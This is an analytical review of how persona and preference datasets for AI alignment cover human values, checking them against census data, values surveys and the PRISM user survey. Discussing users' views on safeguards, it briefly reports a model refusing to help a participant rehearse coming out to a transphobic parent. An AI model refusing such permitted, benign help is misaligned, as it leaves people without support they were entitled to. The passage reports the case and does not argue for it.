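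The personas in this set closely match the official population on sex, age group and province. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared the shares of all 204 combinations of these attributes, added up the absolute differences and halved the total. The result is the largest possible error in the share of any group defined by these attributes. It was 1.81 percentage points against the resident register for April 2026 and 0.56 points against the 2024 census of Korean nationals.

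The fit was worse, at 1.42 points, against the 2024 census total that includes foreign residents (about 1.9 million adults). Song and Hong did not set out to identify the statistics that NVIDIA used, and the comparison can't show whether any persona is a foreigner. But the worse fit is what one would expect if the set represents Korean citizens better than everyone living in Korea.

Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, found much larger errors in other combinations in the same set. According to NVIDIA's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study each "influence occupation assignment independently", although in real life they interact. Korean engineering graduates are 14.84 percentage points more likely than humanities graduates to work as plant and machine operators, but among the personas the gap is only 1.00 point. The personas'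 rate of military service is also too low, at 1.1% to 1.7% at every age, compared with 26% to 29% in a baseline derived from conscription.

Women's share of male-dominated occupations is also two to three times too high. Bae notes that a deliberate attempt to avoid stereotypes would produce the same pattern, and that whether the combination of sex and occupation fails the test depends on how one sorts the job titles. Some individual attributes don't match either. The share of people with bachelor's degrees is 7.1 percentage points too high, and the share who are unmarried is 9.3 points too low.

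The two checks are compatible, because NVIDIA documents no independence assumption for sex, age and province. For preference data, this means a dataset can record a trait, with roughly the right number of people in each category, and still be missing the people who combine it with another trait. A developer who wants to know what kind of instructions engineers on a factory floor prefer will find too few such engineers among these personas.

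### Traits from web pages and chats

PersonaHub is a collection of a billion personas. According to *DEEPPERSONA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 generates its profiles, each about five lines long, from a wide range of texts. There is no fixed list of attributes, so GPT-4 determines which traits each profile includes. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o count the attributes, it found an average of 3.98 per profile. The collection can mention a huge variety of occupations and hobbies, but most profiles leave most traits blank. If only some profiles mention religion, researchers can't compare the share of religious people in PersonaHub with a census.

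Traits also correlate differently in public persona sets than they do in people. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) compares several sets with human data from psychological tests. In two of the sets, the correlations between traits differed from the human ones by an average of 0.44 and 0.61, on a scale from −1 to 1. Selecting personas so that the whole group matched the human data brought large improvements, which suggests that the problem lies partly in which personas the sets include, not only in how each profile is written.

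Wang and colleagues built DeepPersona to provide much longer profiles, using a list of attributes drawn from data. They used GPT-4.1-mini to filter about 64,000 exchanges between users and chatbots, and it kept the 62,224 in which it judged that knowing more about the user would improve the answer. The same model then extracted attributes from each exchange and arranged them in chains such as lifestyle, food preference, vegan. Merging attributes that were at least 70% similar produced a tree with 8,496 entries.

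The tree is only partly data-driven. Wang and colleagues wrote its 12 top categories by hand, and the filter moved any attribute that fell outside them into the nearest match or discarded it. The categories are broad. They include health, cultural and social context, and "Core Values, Beliefs, and Philosophy", and AlignX has no counterpart of similar breadth for any of these three. A single source supplied 60,000 of the exchanges, which limits their variety. An attribute gets into the tree only if it came up in a chat, and people who ask for a packing list or a budget may never mention their faith, even if it would affect how they wanted a different question answered.

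Having a category for values does not guarantee varied values. Wang and colleagues create each person by drawing age, gender, occupation and location from tables, so that the model can't default to typical cases. They then have the model write the person's values, outlook and life stories, and fill in about 200 further attributes from the tree. They instruct it to write a value system that is positive, negative or neutral, chosen at random, and that avoids "being related to the community as much as possible". The instructions for outlook, life stories and hobbies contain similar warnings.

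Wang and colleagues probably added these warnings because language models overuse the theme of community. But the warnings also make people whose first loyalty is to a village, a congregation or an extended family less likely to appear. One line in a prompt can thus exclude a common set of values from a dataset, even one with thousands of entries and a heading for values.

Wang and colleagues tested the personas by having 100 from each of six countries answer six questions from the World Values Survey. On most measures, their answers were closer to real respondents' answers than those from shorter personas or from a model told only to answer as someone from that country. They still differed considerably from the real answers, with the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions averaging 0.30 to 0.34, where 0 is a perfect match. In a separate personality test, the published DeepPersona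 results for Argentina and India are identical to three decimal places on all four measures. This suggests either a mistake in the table or that the personas' nationality made almost no difference.

### Which traits recur across studies

Batzner and colleagues reviewed 63 peer-reviewed papers, published between January 2023 and April 2025, that use personas with language models. They counted how many explicitly mention each persona attribute.

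| Attribute | Papers | Share of the 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 40% |
| Age | 19 | 30% |
| Race or ethnicity | 17 | 27% |
| Political views | 16 | 25% |
| Education | 14 | 22% |
| Religion | 12 | 19% |
| Non-binary gender | 7 | 11% |
| Economic status, language, disability | 5 each | 8% each |
| Sexual orientation | 3 | 5% |
| Veteran status | 1 | 2% |

Thirty of the 63 papers name no sociodemographic attribute in their main text. Some of these use personas made of tastes, such as a love of visiting Disney World. A third of the 63 papers reuse an existing dataset unchanged, often PersonaChat, so a gap in one popular dataset can spread to many studies. Only 22 papers discuss whether their personas represent anyone in particular, and 27 are aimed at the general population rather than a specific group.

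Political views and religion are more common in the reviewed papers than their absence from AlignX would suggest, so researchers evidently know that these traits matter. Disability and sexual orientation are rare almost everywhere. Their absence matters more in some studies than in others. A persona for testing how a chatbot writes film dialogue may not need a disability, but one for testing advice about exercise or travel probably does. The counts don't measure how well a paper uses an attribute, so a persona that consists of the sentence "Your race is Black" would count towards race or ethnicity. Batzner and colleagues searched only for papers with "persona" in the title or abstract at leading AI conferences, so the review largely excludes work from the social sciences, where such attributes may be more common.

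### Choosing traits from published research

None of these lists began with evidence about which traits affect the behaviour in question. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that evidence in *MetaPersona*, using 11,638 empirical studies of people from psychology, political science, economics, sociology, communication and general science journals. GPT-5.2 read each paper's title and abstract and listed the variables the researchers had measured and which of them predicted others. For one study of political misinformation, it listed party loyalty, political knowledge, anger, anxiety and exposure to corrections.

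Given a new task, the system finds 20 relevant papers and merges their variables into a network. Each psychological trait gets a score:

score = papers linking demographics to the trait + papers linking the trait to the outcome

The three traits with the highest scores go into the persona, and the system estimates their values from the person's demographics. One of the traits chosen for predicting who believes false headlines is cognitive reflection (the habit of checking one's first intuition), which few people would have thought to put on a general-purpose list.

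Ye and colleagues compared these personas with survey answers from real people. When GPT-5.2 played the personas, its average error in predicting how well someone distinguishes true headlines from false ones was 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.257 using demographics alone. On whether governments should reduce income differences, the personas did slightly worse, with an average error of 0.832 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.812 using demographics alone. These tests cover opinions and skills, so they don't show how well traits predict a choice between two replies.

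Two annotators checked GPT-5.2's annotations of 100 papers and found 91% good enough to use. The scoring rule is a more serious weakness, because it counts papers and ignores the size of the effects they found. A trait with a weak effect in 15 of the 20 papers will score higher than a trait with a strong effect in two. Ye and colleagues also limited the collection to highly ranked journals and to papers with at least 20 citations, which favours established topics. If few social scientists have studied how disability affects people's attitudes to a subject, MetaPersona will rarely select disability for a persona, however much it matters to disabled users.

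## Which survey dimensions are missing from the lists?

Social scientists measured disagreement about values long before preference datasets existed, so their surveys offer an outside check on the lists behind the Multifaceted Collection and AlignX. The best known is the World Values Survey, which covers subjects from religion and family to politics and work. The European Values Study shares many of its questions, and researchers merge the two into the Integrated Values Survey. Together they had reached 117 countries or territories and more than 638,000 respondents by 2020, according to *Variations and trends in cultural values across 105 countries, 1980 to 2020* (2020).

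### Two axes from ten questions

The World Values Survey has several hundred variables. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart, who founded the survey, and Christian Welzel summarise the differences between countries with two axes. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, ties between parents and children, and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which give these less weight. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour quality of life and having a say in decisions.

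Inglehart found the axes with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that can reproduce the correlations among many variables. He treated each country as a single case, using its people's average answers as the data. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) reports that two dimensions in his 1997 analysis accounted for over half of the variation between countries in more than twenty variables. The same two emerged from the surveys of 1995 to 1998, even though that analysis included 23 new countries.

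Five questions per axis are enough to reproduce this result. *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to the variables, gives the wording of all ten questions and shows how strongly each correlates with its axis across 65 societies.

| Axis | Answer at the traditional or survival end | Correlation with the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional versus secular-rational | God is very important in my life | 0.91 |
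| | Children should learn obedience and religious faith rather than independence and determination | 0.88 |
| | Abortion is never justifiable | 0.78 |
| | I have a strong sense of national pride | 0.78 |
| | Greater respect for authority would be a good thing | 0.72 |
| Survival versus self-expression | Order and stable prices matter more than free speech and a say in government | 0.86 |
| | I am not very happy | 0.81 |
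| | Homosexuality is never justifiable | 0.78 |
| | I have not signed a petition and would not | 0.77 |
| | You have to be very careful about trusting people | 0.56 |

These correlations are high partly because the axes are weighted combinations of the same ten answers. Correlations with questions not used to build the axes are better evidence that the axes capture something broad. The share of people who say a main goal of their life has been to make their parents proud correlates with traditional values at 0.83. The belief that men make better political leaders than women correlates with survival values at 0.88.

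Two rows of the table combine several answers. For the row on children, respondents choose up to five qualities that a child should learn at home. Each quality scores 1 if they choose it and 2 if they don't, and the index is

(religious faith + obedience) − (independence + determination)

A parent who chooses faith and obedience but neither of the others scores (1 + 1) − (2 + 2) = −2, and a parent who does the reverse scores +2. For the row on order and prices, respondents pick the two most important of four national goals. They score 1 if they pick order and prices, 3 if they pick free speech and a say in government, and 2 if they pick one from each pair.

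Inglehart's ten questions are indicators, chosen because a few questions can stand in for many others. A low rate of petition-signing places a country near the survival end of the survival/self-expression axis, but the axis measures a much broader set of values.

### Ten values in a circle

Factor analysis starts from people's answers, whereas Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, derives ten basic values from three requirements of human life: people have to meet their biological needs, coordinate with one another, and keep their groups alive. Conformity is one of the ten, because groups can't function unless their members restrain impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction is another, and it comes partly from a need for mastery.

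In one of Schwartz's questionnaires, respondents read descriptions of imaginary people and rate how similar they are to each one, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". To measure benevolence, one item describes a person who finds it important to take care of those they are close to.

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, so that neighbouring values have similar motives and opposite values conflict. For example, stimulation lies across the circle from tradition because someone who seeks novelty will often have to break with custom. Samples from 67 nations support this arrangement. It also implies that if an attitude correlates most positively with one value and most negatively with another, the correlations should decline steadily from the first value to the second in both directions around the circle.

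Schwartz gives an example connecting his values to one of Inglehart's questions. More than 35,000 people in the European Social Survey said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave more weight to conformity and tradition tended to agree less, and those who gave more weight to hedonism and universalism tended to agree more.

Schwartz also looked for missing values by asking researchers in 18 countries to add items that they thought mattered in their own culture and might not be on the questionnaire. Each new item correlated as expected with one of the ten existing values, and no eleventh value appeared. Schwartz accepts that nobody can prove such a list complete, but his method is a much better test of completeness than the low correlations between entries that Li and colleagues report for AlignX, because it invited outsiders to name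 what was missing.

A later version divides the ten values into 19. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) tested this version on 6,059 people from ten countries. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups who answered a questionnaire based on the 19 values. The ten broad values are a more lenient standard for a preference taxonomy than the 19, because an entry can match a broad value without covering all its parts.

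### Frameworks from the workplace

Two other well-known frameworks come from surveys of employees. Geert Hofstede, a psychologist at IBM in the late 1960s and early 1970s, collected data from over 100,000 people in more than 30 countries, according to LibreTexts' *Value Dimensions of Culture*. His original four dimensions were power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. Long-term orientation and indulgence came later.

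*Culture, Leadership, and Organizations* reports the GLOBE project's survey of over 17,000 middle managers in banking, food processing and telecommunications across 62 societies. GLOBE has nine cultural dimensions: power distance, uncertainty avoidance, institutional collectivism, in-group collectivism, gender egalitarianism, assertiveness, future orientation, performance orientation and humane orientation. The project mainly studied leadership, and its leadership questionnaire has 112 items on what leaders are like and how they behave.

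Neither Hofstede's dimensions nor Inglehart's axes are a good standard for judging a list of personal preferences. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues note in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?* that Hofstede found his four dimensions among countries but no matching ones among individuals. Malaysia and Denmark can be compared on power distance, but one Malaysian employee may have no meaningful score. Inglehart's axes also come from country averages, but a single person can answer the underlying questions, such as how important God is to them. The comparison below therefore uses Inglehart's ten questions and Schwartz's ten values.

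### What counts as a match

An entry in a preference taxonomy matches a survey question if knowing a person's position on the entry is enough to know their answer to the question. The tables mark such a match "yes". They mark it "partly" if the position would give only part of the answer, and "doubtful" if the match depends on a generous reading of the entry. These are judgements about wording, and neither Lee and colleagues nor Li and colleagues designed their lists to match these surveys.

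A list entry can share a subject with a survey dimension without covering it. AlignX has an entry for liking "parenting", but people who like reading about parenting disagree about whether children should learn obedience. An entry can also correlate with a dimension without covering it. AlignX records age, and Schwartz expects older people to care more about tradition, but many old people are atheists.

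Each entry in the Multifaceted Collection describes a kind of reply, so a person's position on an entry is whether they want that kind of reply. The comparison uses the handwritten descriptions, which have no heading for religion or nationality. Some of the generated descriptions may touch on either topic where a prompt does.

### The ten Inglehart-Welzel questions

| Survey question | Multifaceted Collection | AlignX |
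|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | No | No |
| Obedience and faith, or independence and determination, in children | No | Partly: deference, autonomy, counteraction |
| Abortion | No | No |
| National pride | No | No |
| Respect for authority | Doubtful: "Liberalism" | Partly: deference |
| Order and prices, or free speech and a say | No | Doubtful: physical safety |
| Happiness | No | Doubtful: neuroticism |
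| Homosexuality | No | No |
| Signing petitions | No | No |
| Trust in other people | No | Doubtful: agreeableness |

AlignX partly matches two of the ten questions and has doubtful matches for three. The Multifaceted Collection has one doubtful match.

AlignX does best on the qualities that children should learn. Deference is close to obedience, autonomy to independence, and counteraction (the need to try again after failure) to determination. Only religious faith has no equivalent. The match is still partial because AlignX records what people need for themselves, and parents may want their children to be more obedient than they are themselves. Respect for authority raises the same problem, since someone who hates taking orders may think other people should show the police more respect.

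Three of AlignX's other entries are less related to the survey questions than they appear. "Need for Order" means neatness and avoiding chaos, so it has little to do with maintaining order in the nation. A concern for physical safety might lead someone to put national order first, but it might equally lead them to improve their home security. Personality questionnaires often treat trust as one part of agreeableness, but AlignX records only whether agreeableness is high or low, so social trust has no entry of its own. In the sample persona from Li and colleagues, a young executive with low agreeableness "prefers direct communication", which concerns manners more than whether most people can be trusted.

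In the Multifaceted Collection, "Liberalism" could indicate a person's attitude to authority if the term is used as it is in personality research. "Authoritative" doesn't indicate that attitude, since it describes a reply that sounds confident and expert. "Moral and ethical" doesn't indicate a person's view on abortion, because opponents and supporters of legal abortion both want moral advice but disagree about which advice is moral.

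Neither list has even a doubtful match for the questions about God, abortion, homosexuality, national pride or petitions. One new entry might narrow several of these gaps. Religious commitment, for example, would help predict a person's views on abortion and homosexuality, though imperfectly, because many religious people accept both.

### The ten Schwartz values

AlignX does much better against Schwartz's values.

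| Value | What people who hold it seek | Multifaceted Collection | AlignX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Doubtful: "Intellectual openness", "Curious" | Yes: autonomy |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Doubtful: "Excitement-seeking", "Adventurousness" | Partly: openness |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Doubtful: "Immoderation" | Partly: play |
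| Achievement | Success by social standards | Doubtful: "Achievement-striving" | Yes: personal achievement, recognition |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Doubtful: "Assertiveness" | Yes: dominance |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Doubtful: "Cautiousness" | Partly: physical safety |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking social rules | Doubtful: "Dutifulness", "Polite" | Yes: deference |
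| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Doubtful: "Liberalism", reversed | Doubtful: deference |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Doubtful: "Altruistic", "Kind" | Yes: nurturance, affiliation |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Partly: "Culturally inclusive" | Doubtful: nurturance, environmental safety |

AlignX clearly matches five of Schwartz's values and partly matches three. Four of the five clear matches come from Henry Murray's list of needs. They overlap because Murray listed human motives, and Schwartz intended his theory to organise the needs, motives and goals that earlier theorists had proposed. The structure is also similar. When Li and colleagues looked for related entries by hand, they classed autonomy and deference as opposites, just as self-direction and conformity conflict in Schwartz's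 circle.

Li and colleagues include the Big Five traits in their list but not Schwartz's ten values, even though their source for the Big Five is a 2002 study, co-written by Schwartz, of how those traits relate to personal values.

The matches are weakest for tradition and universalism. Schwartz distinguishes conformity, which means deferring to people one deals with often, such as parents, teachers and bosses, from tradition, which means accepting religious and cultural customs. AlignX's deference entry stresses obedience, so it fits conformity better. A devout nurse who argues with every manager would get a low deference label, but she might still want advice on night shifts that assumes she is fasting for Ramadan. The omission is less damaging because tradition and conformity are neighbours in Schwartz's circle, so deference labels should carry some information about tradition, but the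 questions about national pride have no such neighbour.

AlignX would do less well against the 19-value version, which separates personal security from the security of society. Its physical safety entry would match personal security, but nothing would match the security of society, so the partial match counted above would become one match and one gap.

The Multifaceted Collection has at least one word that resembles each of the ten values, but nine of the ten matches are doubtful because the words describe replies rather than users. A user who enjoys an adventurous reply may not want an adventurous life, and a ruthless salesman may prefer a kind reply. "Culturally inclusive" is a somewhat stronger match because a user who insists on it shows some of the tolerance that belongs to universalism. Lee and colleagues also cite earlier work on moral judgement and cultural alignment among their inspirations,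 but only two of the 107 descriptions come under morality.

A "yes" in the table means only that AlignX lists the value; its labels may still be inaccurate. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested labels from two datasets in which people or models had judged which values a text seemed to express. They asked other people how similar each text was to their own thoughts, and measured those people's values with a questionnaire. The original label matched the values of the people who identified with the text for only 5% of items in one dataset and 10% in the other. These rates may not carry over to AlignX, because its labels describe the writer of a comment rather than the readers who agree with it. But Qwen has to make a similar guess when it infers from a few lines on Reddit whether the writer has a strong need for deference.

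### Do survey questions matter in a chat?

One could object that a preference taxonomy loses nothing by omitting a value that never affects which reply a person prefers. Users don't usually mention their level of national pride when they ask a chatbot for help, and many prompts in the Multifaceted Collection are coding questions, where a user's view of God makes no difference.

The objection succeeds for some of the ten questions. Happiness helps place countries on the survival axis, but it isn't a value, and a developer has no reason to give happy and unhappy users different views on economic policy. Signing a petition is a political action, and it would be better to record directly whatever it reveals about a person's outlook. Adding these two questions to a taxonomy would copy the survey's proxies without recording the beliefs they stand for.

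An omission is serious when people disagree about the topic, ordinary prompts allow replies that differ on it, and no other entry carries the same information. Religion and sexual morality meet these conditions for both lists. People ask chatbots how to raise children, mourn a parent, plan a wedding or talk to a son who has just come out, and a good reply for a devout user may be a poor one for a secular user. Leaving religion out of the reply can't always avoid the problem, since some users will find an answer about mourning incomplete without it. National pride probably meets the conditions too, though in fewer conversations, such as those about history or military service. Trust may matter when someone asks whether to lend money to a neighbour, but the user's description of the neighbour should count for more than the user's general outlook.

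The objection is also a poor defence of AlignX, because Li and colleagues included stationery, camping and cars, which affect few replies outside their own subjects. If topics should be chosen by how often they matter, religion should be included before stationery.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that replies to real prompts can imply different answers to survey questions. The researchers paired each of the ten Inglehart-Welzel questions and 14 others from the World Values Survey with a prompt that someone wrote for PRISM, such as one asking whether family is important. GPT-4o then wrote two replies to each prompt that implied opposite answers to the survey question without quoting it. Human checkers judged 98.6% of the samples for the ten Inglehart-Welzel questions valid.

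This shows that such prompts exist, but not that they are common. Ghate and colleagues searched for prompts that fitted the survey, and many PRISM participants had been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects. They also kept only the conversations in which GPT-4.1 always identified the right reply when given only the relevant preferences, which removed pairs of replies that differed too subtly.

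Han and colleagues come closer to testing whether values affect how people react to replies. They collected 104 questions from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question. Each of the 520 replies was rated by an average of 46 people for how similar it was to their own thoughts, and the raters then filled in Schwartz's questionnaire. Of the 5,200 correlations between a reply's ratings and one of the ten values, 549 were statistically significant and stronger than 0.3 in either direction.

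With 46 raters, about 4% of the correlations, or roughly 220, would pass both tests by chance even if values had no effect on the ratings. The actual count was 549, so the link between values and reactions to replies seems real, but a large share of the individual correlations may be flukes. Han and colleagues also selected questions that could bring out different values, and they asked about agreement rather than which of two replies people would choose.

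Yao and colleagues found that users seldom explained their choices by agreement with values, which suggests that values have little influence on those choices, though people may not notice what influences them. But the Community Alignment paper offers more direct evidence that people's choices between replies to everyday prompts do vary along the Inglehart-Welzel axes. The evidence supports treating the absence of religion and sexual morality as a real omission in a dataset that includes personal advice, but gives much less reason to worry about a dataset of coding questions.

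### Differences between countries and between people

A dimension can separate countries very well and still reveal little about individuals. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) presents the theory that human belief systems "boil down to these two major dimensions", but the published figures don't support so broad a claim about individuals. Inglehart's figure of over half, for more than twenty variables, and Ghate and colleagues' figure of 70–75%, for the ten questions, are both shares of the variation between countries. Both are based on national averages, so they leave out all the disagreement among people in the same country.

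To see how much this matters, suppose that differences between national averages make up 10% of all the variation in people's answers to some question, and that the two axes account for 72% of those differences. The share of all variation that a country's position on the axes accounts for is then

0.10 × 0.72 ≈ 0.07

or 7%. If national differences made up 30% of all variation, the result would be 22%. A developer who knew only a user's country could therefore predict the user's answer much less well than the figure of 70–75% suggests.

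The correlations in the table of survey questions have the same limitation. Countries where more people say they are happy also tend to be more tolerant of homosexuality, but prosperity may explain both, and the correlation doesn't show that happy people in Poland are more tolerant than unhappy people there.

The axes are also less separate among people than among countries. Inglehart's method makes them uncorrelated across countries, but when Ghate and colleagues sorted about 94,000 respondents by their answers, 41.0% had both traditional and survival values and 29.0% had both secular and self-expression values. Together these groups make up 70% of respondents, compared with about 51% if the axes were unrelated. However, the scoring of individual answers could have created this link.

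In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) also found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which of Schwartz's values matter most. They used three datasets, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. Values related to autonomy, relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere. Only conformity showed the pattern they would expect of a value that people share within a culture but not across cultures. AlignX covers conformity through deference, so it includes the Schwartz value that best fits the idea of a national culture.

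*Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* seems to give countries a larger role. Using data from 65 societies, it finds that members of different religions within a society differ much less in their values than societies differ from one another. The two results are compatible because the average Catholic and the average Protestant in one country can hold similar views even if individual Catholics disagree widely among themselves.

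If most disagreement about a value is between people in the same country, the value still belongs in a preference taxonomy, but a user's nationality is a poor substitute for asking about it. A religious label may not be much better. To learn whether a user wants advice that takes faith seriously, researchers would do better to ask how important God is in the user's life than to record that the user is Catholic or lives in Poland.

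## What do users say they want from an AI, and do the lists contain it?

Asking people how an AI should behave checks the lists more directly than a values survey does. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,500 people in late 2023. Before talking to any model, each participant rated the importance of eight attributes and wrote a short set of instructions for an imaginary AI. They then talked to real models, usually in six conversations, and rated the replies. PRISM records both what people said they wanted and which replies they rated highly.

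Kirk and colleagues' data describe English-speaking online workers from many countries better than they describe those countries' populations. All the participants came from Prolific, a crowdwork platform that screened them for fluent English. They were born in 75 countries but lived in 38. Nearly half lived in the United States (25.7%) or Britain (22.7%), where the researchers recruited samples designed to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Nobody reported living in India, China, Nigeria or Indonesia. About 65% of the participants were White and 59% had a degree. Regional labels can also be misleading, since 94% of the participants from the Middle East were from Israel.

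### Eight attributes

The eight attributes were factuality, fluency, helpfulness, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints, personalisation, and how far replies reflect the user's own values or culture. Participants used a 0–100 slider to rate their agreement that each was important. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread. Like "No severe errors" in the Multifaceted Collection, these three are of little use for distinguishing one person's preferences from another's.

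Ratings for reflecting the user's values averaged only 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so people disagreed widely about whether an AI should do this at all. A dataset that gives every user a set of values for the model to match can't represent someone who doesn't want the model to match their values. In addition, 332 participants wrote something in a box marked "Other", which suggests the eight attributes left out things they cared about.

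### Six axes from people's own words

People could raise anything they liked in their written instructions, though Kirk and colleagues prompted them to mention unwanted content and differences between settings such as professional work and storytelling. Half of the instructions were 40 words or shorter. The most frequent adjective was "factual", with 221 uses, followed by "accurate" (113) and "human" (106). These counts don't show whether people wanted the quality an adjective describes, since some wanted the AI to seem human and others wanted it not to pretend to be.

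Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) recovered the direction in *PRISM-X* by having GPT-5.4 turn each instruction into pairs of opposites, then grouping similar pairs with a clustering algorithm.

| Axis | One pole | The other pole |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Short and direct | Elaborate and exploratory |
| Factual reliability | Accurate and based on evidence | Speculative or made up |
| Civility | Polite and respectful | Blunt or rude |
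| Neutrality | Balanced, with no opinions | Takes sides |
| Content restriction | Strong safeguards | Open and uncensored |
| Human warmth | Friendly, empathetic, human-like | Distant and machine-like |

The researchers chose the number of axes, six, because the algorithm must be given the number of groups in advance. When they grouped single topics instead of opposites, they chose 20 groups, and citing sources, admitting uncertainty, avoiding profanity and personalised guidance each got their own group. The method also gives every wish an opposite, even if nobody wants that opposite. Few people presumably want an AI that makes things up, so factual reliability probably divides users much less than warmth or content restriction does.

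### The same instructions, coded as values

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorts all 1,500 instructions using ValueCompass, a list of values based on Schwartz's theory. It marks each mention of a value as a request, a rejection or a mixed view.

Schwartz's theory concerns what people want from life and needed changes before it could describe what they want from an AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale added one category for how human the AI seems and another for whether it seeks a relationship with the user. They also altered three existing categories. "Social order" came to mean the AI's safeguards, "influential" came to include bias and attempts to sway users, and "pleasure" came to include humour.

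| Category | Request it | Mixed | Reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendly, caring help | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Protection from danger | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| Adapting to the user or setting | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Seeming human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Safeguards on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Seeking a relationship | 43 | 2 | 15 |
| Privacy | 30 | 7 | 4 |
| Influencing users, or being biased | 12 | 5 | 265 |

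Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of participants requested. To find the values that divide people, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale took the smaller of the requests and the rejections and divided it by all mentions:

controversy = min(requests, rejections) / mentions

The score is 0 when nobody disagrees and 0.5 when people split evenly. Seeming human scores 76/229, or 0.33, safeguards score 38/162, or 0.23, and truthfulness scores 0. The dimensions with high scores are the most important to include in a preference taxonomy, provided enough people mention them. "Spiritual life" scores the maximum of 0.5, but only from one request and one rejection.

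These counts are approximate, because one researcher coded all the instructions, a second coded only a tenth of them, and their agreement beyond chance was only moderate, at 0.49 out of 1. The gap between truthfulness and everything else is far too large to be a coding error, but the order of the next few categories could easily change. The coding scheme also left out requests for brevity or a particular style, so one of the six axes in *PRISM-X* has no row here. People also had little room in 40 words to mention wishes they take for granted, so a low count is weak evidence that they don't care.

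Participants who said they wanted truth meant different things by it. Some asked for expert consensus and citations. Others wanted every side laid out so they could judge for themselves, and a few wanted facts that political correctness might suppress. One participant asked a model about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the correct answers as propaganda. A single truthfulness score, like the one GPT-4 gives in UltraFeedback, can't represent these differences.

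Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point to a similar pattern in the Global AI Dialogues, a study of laypeople in Nigeria, Germany and Japan. Participants broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible, but the Nigerians took "accessible" to mean good output, while the Germans and Japanese took it to mean personalisation. Such public input is still narrow. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which asked the public what principles a model should follow, included only Americans.

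### What the lists have and lack

The table compares users' wishes with four of the shorter lists and with PRISM's own eight attributes. The labels mean the same as in the comparison with values surveys.

| What users raise | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 | Personalized Soups | PRISM's attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | No | No | Yes: verbosity | Yes: informativeness | No |
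| Factual reliability | Doubtful: helpfulness | Yes: truthfulness | Yes: correctness | No | Yes: factuality |
| Civility | Doubtful: harmlessness | No | No | Partly: style | No |
| Neutrality | No | No | No | No | Partly: viewpoints |
| Content restriction | Partly: harmlessness | No | No | No | Partly: safety |
| Human warmth | No | No | No | Yes: style | No |
| Openness about being a machine | No | Doubtful: honesty | No | No | No |

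The lists cover brevity and factual reliability best. The longer lists add many items on tone and users' interests, which improve coverage of warmth and civility much more than of the other rows.

Neutrality is the most common of the wishes that the lists cover poorly, with 18% of participants objecting to an AI that is biased or tries to influence people. This wish complicates the case for adding values to the lists, because a religious user who wants an impartial AI may not want one that argues from their faith. A dataset would need to record both the user's values and whether the AI should express them. Participants also complained of different biases (a Western slant, a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and a "woke/liberal" one), so a reply that seems neutral to one of them may seem slanted to another.

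Harmlessness covers only one side of the disagreement about refusals. The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF counts the less harmful reply as the better one, which tends to favour caution. Some PRISM participants saw safeguards as censorship, and others wanted to be able to override them after a warning. One participant described a model's refusal to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. A user like this may still want the model to refuse other requests, and a single scale from cautious to permissive would not record that.

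An AI can be friendly without pretending to be a person. One participant knew that an AI has no feelings but thought that "a false compassion would go a long way", while another found human-like behaviour "very creepy". The style dimension in *Personalized Soups* can separate warm replies from cold ones, but it can't identify a user who wants warmth from an AI that is open about being a machine.

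Only 41 participants mentioned privacy, so it is not a leading wish in these data. Preference datasets are also poorly suited to measuring how much users care about it, because the two replies a user chooses between can't differ in what a company does with the conversation afterwards.

Many wishes came with conditions, such as that the AI should not sound human or use abusive language unless the user asks. A taxonomy that records one position per user on each dimension omits these conditions. A dataset could keep them by storing a default and its exceptions, but none of the lists in the table does this.

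### Where religion and tradition went

People's instructions rarely mention the values behind the largest gaps between the lists and values surveys. Five participants asked for something that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale classed as devoutness, and one for honouring elders. If users cared about these values, one might expect more requests for them.

The sample explains part of the low counts for religion. According to *PRISM-X*, about half of the original participants described themselves as non-religious, and only 31 of the 1,500 were Muslim and five were Hindu. The question also asked for principles that an AI should follow in every task, and even a devout person has no reason to want religion to shape an AI's help with a spreadsheet. The low counts are therefore evidence against making religion a setting for every reply, but not against recording it for use in personal advice.

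### Two years later

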